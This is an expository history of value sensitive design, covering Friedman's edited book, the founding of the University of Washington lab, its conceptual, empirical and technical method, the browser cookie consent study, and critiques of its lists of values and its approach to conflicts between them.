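The exercise also considered people who would be affected by the system without using it directly, a principle missing from the discussion of user autonomy. Shneiderman and Rose counted the department's staff as primary stakeholders because they would use the system directly. The secondary stakeholders included the young people, their families, victims and the citizens of Maryland. Shneiderman and Rose noted that these labels don't measure how much someone stands to lose. For example, a driver never uses the licensing office's computer, but he can lose his licence because of an error in it.

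They were less successful in giving these people a say. The planned questionnaires, interviews and design reviews were for users, and the department's executives would make and enforce the final decisions. The young people appeared in the analysis but had no representative in the process. For ordinary companies, the procedure was optional, with the company's own board or management as the review panel. A designer whose employer cared only about revenue would therefore have a useful checklist but no power to insist on its use. Teachers also took up the idea, and *A History of Social Impact Analysis* describes how students came to write such statements for real clients.

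### Privacy on the road

The book's final chapter dealt with a project too large for any single design team. Companies, governments and research institutes were planning electronic systems to collect tolls, give drivers traffic information and eventually control cars automatically. Agre and Harbs (1994) had warned in an article with the same title as the chapter, *Social Choice about Privacy*, that some proposed designs would collect vast amounts of data on where individuals travelled.

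Philip Agre thought the technical part of the problem could be solved. The writer Howard Rheingold quoted him as saying that encryption could give drivers the convenience without compromising their privacy. For example, a car might pay its toll in digital cash instead of transmitting an account number that identifies its owner.

The harder problem was getting anyone to choose that design. Agre and Mailloux (1997) examined how road systems might interact with the computing profession, standards bodies, marketing organisations and government agencies. An engineer who favours digital cash can do little if the agreed standard requires an account number. Agre called for full public debate in a message that circulated on the Cypherpunks mailing list, and he thought such debate might also lead to better technology. This view is a useful corrective to advice aimed at individual designers because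 it places some of the most important decisions outside the design team.

### One approach or several?

In September 1999, Michael L. Gordon called Friedman's book "interesting and important" in *Computing Reviews*. He thought Nissenbaum's chapter on computer bugs and accountability was alone "worth the trip (or click) to the bookstore". These quotations come from the distributor's page for the book, which is unlikely to include unfavourable reviews, so they are weak evidence of how readers in general received it.

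The book gathered separate projects under one name. Suchman, Winograd and Malone had written their chapters for a debate about office software, before Friedman named the approach. Nass's group ran laboratory experiments, Shneiderman and Rose adapted a procedure from environmental law, and Agre and Mailloux analysed institutions. Their conclusions also could not simply be combined. In her 1995 reply, Suchman described the basic premises of Winograd and Flores's work as incompatible with her own beliefs and values.

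The book's chapters shared a subject, and Friedman deserves credit for including people who disagreed with her. A designer could learn from the book to ask who defines a system's categories, whom the system affects besides its users, and whether its manner leads people to trust its advice more than they should, but would have had to work out how to combine these questions in a single project.

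## How did the approach become a laboratory and a method?

After the 1997 book, value sensitive design had a name and a set of examples, but no agreed procedure or institution of its own. It developed both over the next six years with money from the US National Science Foundation. The Value Sensitive Design Research Lab's *funding* page lists a grant for work on web browser security and human values that began in 1998. Grants for informed consent online and for building a research community followed in 1999 and 2000.

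The foundation also paid for two workshops. Friedman organised the first, in Washington, DC, on 20 and 21 May 1999. Four others attended: Nissenbaum, Winograd, the computer security researcher Edward Felten, and Jonathan Grudin, who studied how groups use software. The five wrote a research agenda, which the Value Sensitive Design Research Lab's *outreach* page lists as an unpublished report. They applied the term "value-sensitive design" to many projects whose creators had probably never heard it. That November, Friedman presented the beginnings of the agenda at Stanford to researchers and managers from companies including IBM, Microsoft and Motorola.

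Borning and Friedman held the second workshop in Seattle in September 2000. Friedman and Hendry name 28 participants, including people who had disagreed with Friedman in print, such as Nass and Brey. Nass wanted designers to use people's social responses to computers, and Brey had proposed changes to Friedman's account of bias.

### Three people in three departments

Between the two workshops, Friedman and Kahn moved to the University of Washington, where Alan Borning already worked. The three established the laboratory in 1999. Friedman worked in the Information School, Kahn in the Department of Psychology and Borning in the Department of Computer Science and Engineering.

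Friedman brought the approach and the research on informed consent. Kahn brought experimental psychology, which he used to study how people respond to technological substitutes for nature. Borning brought UrbanSim, a large piece of software under active development that predicts how a city will develop over 20 years or more under different policies. In 1998 he and Paul Waddell had presented a poster on involving users in the design of the land use and transport model that became UrbanSim. The software let the group try its ideas on a system that public agencies might use for contested decisions. Friedman and Hendry write that nobody else has contributed as much to value sensitive design as Borning.

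Friedman and Kahn began developing the approach before they moved to the University of Washington, although it is commonly said that they developed it there from the late 1980s. Friedman finished her doctorate at Berkeley in 1988. She was at Mills and Colby, and Kahn was at Houston, when they published the founding paper in 1992. The article that named the approach and the edited book also came out before the move. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, date its development from "the mid 1990s". Only the work after 1999, including the full account of the method, was done at Washington.

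### The three investigations

Friedman, Kahn and Borning set out the method in a June 2003 draft and published a revised version as a book chapter in 2006. They divided the work into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom a system will affect, which values are at stake and what those values mean. The definitions can change what a team looks for. Some computer scientists had called a system "trustworthy" if it performed as expected, which a team could check by testing the machine. Friedman, Kahn and a colleague instead defined trust as a relationship between people, in which someone believes that others who could harm them would not. A team using this definition would also ask who is behind the machine.

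Empirical investigations concern the people who use a system or are affected by it. Designers can use any method from the social sciences, including interviews, surveys, experiments and physiological measurements. Designers may find that people do not act on the values they say they hold.

Technical investigations concern the technology. Designers can examine how an existing system helps or hinders a value, or build a new system to support that value. For example, some office video systems show colleagues a blurred picture and others a sharp one. The blurred picture gives people more privacy, but their colleagues can see less of who is there and what they are doing.

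The founders expected designers to go back and forth between the three kinds of investigation, using the results of each to revise the others. They suggested that a team could start from a value, a technology or a setting. The team would then identify the people affected, list the benefits and harms to each group, match these to values, define the values and look for conflicts among them.

Value Sensitive Design divides the people a system affects into direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who are everyone else affected by its use. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers had often considered doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers but neglected patients. Shneiderman and Rose had made a similar distinction in their work on juvenile justice. The founders of the laboratory made this distinction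 a routine part of design and added that one person can belong to both groups, such as an urban planner who uses UrbanSim at work and lives in the city it models.

Almost anyone could count as an indirect stakeholder, so the founders advise giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. This is sensible but leaves a lot to judgement, since a team must already know a good deal about the effects before it can decide whom to study.

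### Consent to cookies

The group demonstrated the method early on with cookies, small files that a website stores on a visitor's computer, often to recognise her when she returns. Friedman worked on it with Felten, Millett (her co-author on the study of blame) and Daniel Howe. A Federal Trade Commission report in 2000 had found that 59% of websites that collected identifying information neither told users nor asked for their consent. In a poll the same year, 88% of users said they wanted sites to ask.

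The researchers began with a conceptual investigation of informed consent. They drew on rules for protecting people who take part in medical and behavioural research, and arrived at five criteria:

- Disclosure: the user receives accurate information about the likely benefits and harms.
- Comprehension: she understands it correctly.
- Voluntariness: nobody controls or coerces her decision.
- Competence: she has the mental, emotional and physical capacities needed to consent.
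- Agreement: she has a clear opportunity to accept or decline, and can withdraw later.

They then used these criteria in a technical investigation of how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had handled cookies from 1995 to 1999. By 1999, users could see more about cookies and had more ways to refuse them. But the browsers still did not explain what good or harm a particular cookie might do, and they still accepted every cookie by default. Internet Explorer also made users decline third-party cookies (those from a site other than the one they were visiting) one at a time.

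This analysis is more useful than a general complaint about privacy because it identifies which part of consent was missing. A browser that showed users a cookie's contents still did not give them the information they needed to decide.

In a second technical investigation, the researchers modified Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. Whenever a site set a cookie, a coloured entry appeared in a panel beside the page, red for third-party cookies and green for the rest. A user could ignore the panel or click an entry to learn about that cookie and manage it.

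The empirical part consisted of trials during development, which changed both the concept and the software. If a browser asks for consent too often, users may grow numb to the requests or answer by rote to get rid of them, as some people do with cookie notices. The researchers therefore added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

The study shows how the three investigations fit together, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting browser worked. The founders call it a "proof-of-concept", and neither the draft nor the chapter gives figures on how many people tried the browser or whether they understood cookies better afterwards. The account also deals almost entirely with users, so it does little to show how the method treats indirect stakeholders.

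Kahn's research on office windows fills that gap. His group put people in an office with a view of a fountain and plaza, a large screen showing the same view live, or a covered window. According to the 2003 draft, heart rates recovered from mild stress faster with the real view than with the covered window, while results for the screen varied. But a camera that helps someone in a windowless office also films people crossing the plaza, who may not know about it. The researchers surveyed 750 of these people and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. People in the office with the screen were less worried about this than people outside, so a study of office workers alone would have missed the conflict.

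### Whose list of values?

Friedman's early texts listed important values but did not define "value". The report on the 1999 workshop, for example, listed trust, accountability, freedom from bias, access, autonomy, privacy and consent. Friedman and Nissenbaum had already defined bias and autonomy with some care, but designers had no general test for what else belonged on the list. The founders answered this criticism in the 2003 draft by defining a value as whatever people consider important in life, and this definition became standard after 2006.

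The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that such a broad definition cannot separate moral values from preferences and whims. The founders do emphasise values "with ethical import", and their 2003 draft lists 12 of them, including privacy, human welfare and environmental sustainability. However, the list gives examples rather than a criterion, so this part of her objection stands.

Christopher Le Dantec and colleagues argued in 2009 that starting from a list of values favours those researchers have already studied and may lead them to overlook what participants care about. They preferred to start with the participants, for example by asking them to discuss photographs in interviews.

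The founders had already softened their claims about the list somewhat. In 2003 they had suggested that its 12 values had "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process". By 2006 they had removed that phrase, added courtesy to the list and described it as an aid to thinking. In 2012 Borning and fellow computing researcher Michael Muller defended such lists as useful to teams with little time, provided that readers know who wrote them, in this case Western, upper-middle-class academics. Their argument is a good reply to Le Dantec, because a team can use a list to check for omissions after it has listened to people.

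### Are some values universal?

The founders also held that people everywhere share certain values, though they express them differently. They give the example of Inuit families living in an igloo, who have conventions that protect some forms of privacy even without separate rooms. This view reflects Friedman's training with Turiel, whose work they cite in support.

Borning later criticized the claim that some values are universal. He and Muller warned that people who believe in universal values have sometimes come to see their own group as the keeper of those values, and may impose them on others. They thought the claim had also discouraged researchers from using the approach. Other critics doubted the evidence for universal values. David Saab, for instance, argued in 2008 that privacy and autonomy belong to individualist cultures, and that other cultures put more weight on group cohesion.

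The founders' reply appears in the 2006 chapter but not in the corresponding passage of the draft. They describe universality as an empirical claim, based on psychological and anthropological research, and limit it to some values. This makes the claim more modest, and contrary evidence could overturn it, but it is also less useful to designers. "Everyone values some form of privacy" may well be true, but a team designing an office camera needs to know what the people in that plaza object to. Borning and Muller proposed leaving each researcher free to take and defend a position. The method loses little by this, since the interviews and surveys are worth doing whichever position a researcher takes.

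### Settling conflicts without an ethical theory

Manders-Huits also objected that even if designers identify the right values, the approach gives them no principle for deciding which matters most when two conflict. She recommended that designers choose an ethical theory and state it openly. Anders Albrechtslund had argued in 2007 that without such a commitment, people could use the method to serve harmful values, even those of Nazism.

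The 2006 chapter draws on several ethical traditions without choosing among them. It advises designers to treat most conflicts between values as constraints on the design rather than choices of one value over another. The Mozilla panel, for example, informed users without constantly interrupting them. When no design can satisfy everyone, the founders recommend discussion among stakeholders. If a company or standards committee prefers a design that harms privacy, they suggest producing an alternative, so that critics can show the first design was not the only reasonable option. An alternative design would have helped the engineer in Agre's example who wanted road tolls paid in digital cash, but it would not have given her a vote.

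Borning's work on UrbanSim is a better reply. His team distinguished the values that the software would explicitly support, which were fairness, accountability and democracy, from those that particular stakeholders held. The team tried to show people what each policy would mean for both walkable neighbourhoods and business growth, without ranking the two. This affected the engineering, because modelling walking requires a finer-grained map than modelling only cars. In 2005 the team also drew on discourse ethics, which ties the legitimacy of a decision to open discussion among those it affects.

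That solution suits a public planning tool, whose users can leave the final choice to voters and officials. It is less useful to a team building a browser, because the team has to choose a default setting. Other projects have adopted theories suited to their subjects, such as an ethics of care for hospital robots. By 2019 the approach was explicitly committed to human well-being, justice and dignity. This largely answers Albrechtslund, since nobody could honestly serve Nazi aims under those three values. It answers Manders-Huits only in part, because well-being and justice can conflict. But a designer who adopted a complete ethical theory would still have to persuade colleagues who preferred a different one.

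### One laboratory's approach

Janet Davis and Lisa Nathan, who were among the first doctoral students the founders trained, reviewed the approach in 2014. They observed that the name had begun as a label for unconnected projects but had come to mean a particular set of techniques. The work people cited as representative usually had Friedman or another laboratory member as an author. Davis and Nathan also recalled formative debates in Seattle that were rarely published, which would have made the approach harder for outsiders to judge.

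The founders published their method so that others could examine and extend it, and others did. Davis and Nathan described projects on health care in Africa and online government in India. The researchers in India reported that values and their conflicts were less clear-cut in the field than the method implied. In the Netherlands, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven led work to bring the approach into European research. A 2016 workshop in Leiden drew 41 participants, including Manders-Huits.

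Still, the concern has some merit. Davis, Nathan and Borning were all insiders and were among the people best placed to explain the approach's flaws. Borning and Muller wanted researchers to state their own backgrounds and values in their papers and to quote participants more directly. Many researchers who use the approach now include a section on their own stance.

### The laboratory today

The Value Sensitive Design Lab's *The Lab* page lists Friedman and David Hendry, both of the Information School, as co-directors. Friedman now works on long-term design, the materials computing consumes, bias in technical systems, food resilience and technology policy. Borning, now an emeritus professor, works on accessible public transport and alternatives to surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from personal data. The page does not list Kahn.

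The members also include the linguist Emily Bender, the computer security researcher Tadayoshi Kohno and the legal scholar Ryan Calo. The group has turned parts of its method into tools for other designers. The Envisioning Cards, described on the Value Sensitive Design Lab's *About VSD* page, prompt a team to think about matters such as stakeholders and long-term effects. Designers in one American project used them to consider how a phone might protect homeless young people, and designers in East Africa have used them when planning national health systems. A second edition came out in 2024.
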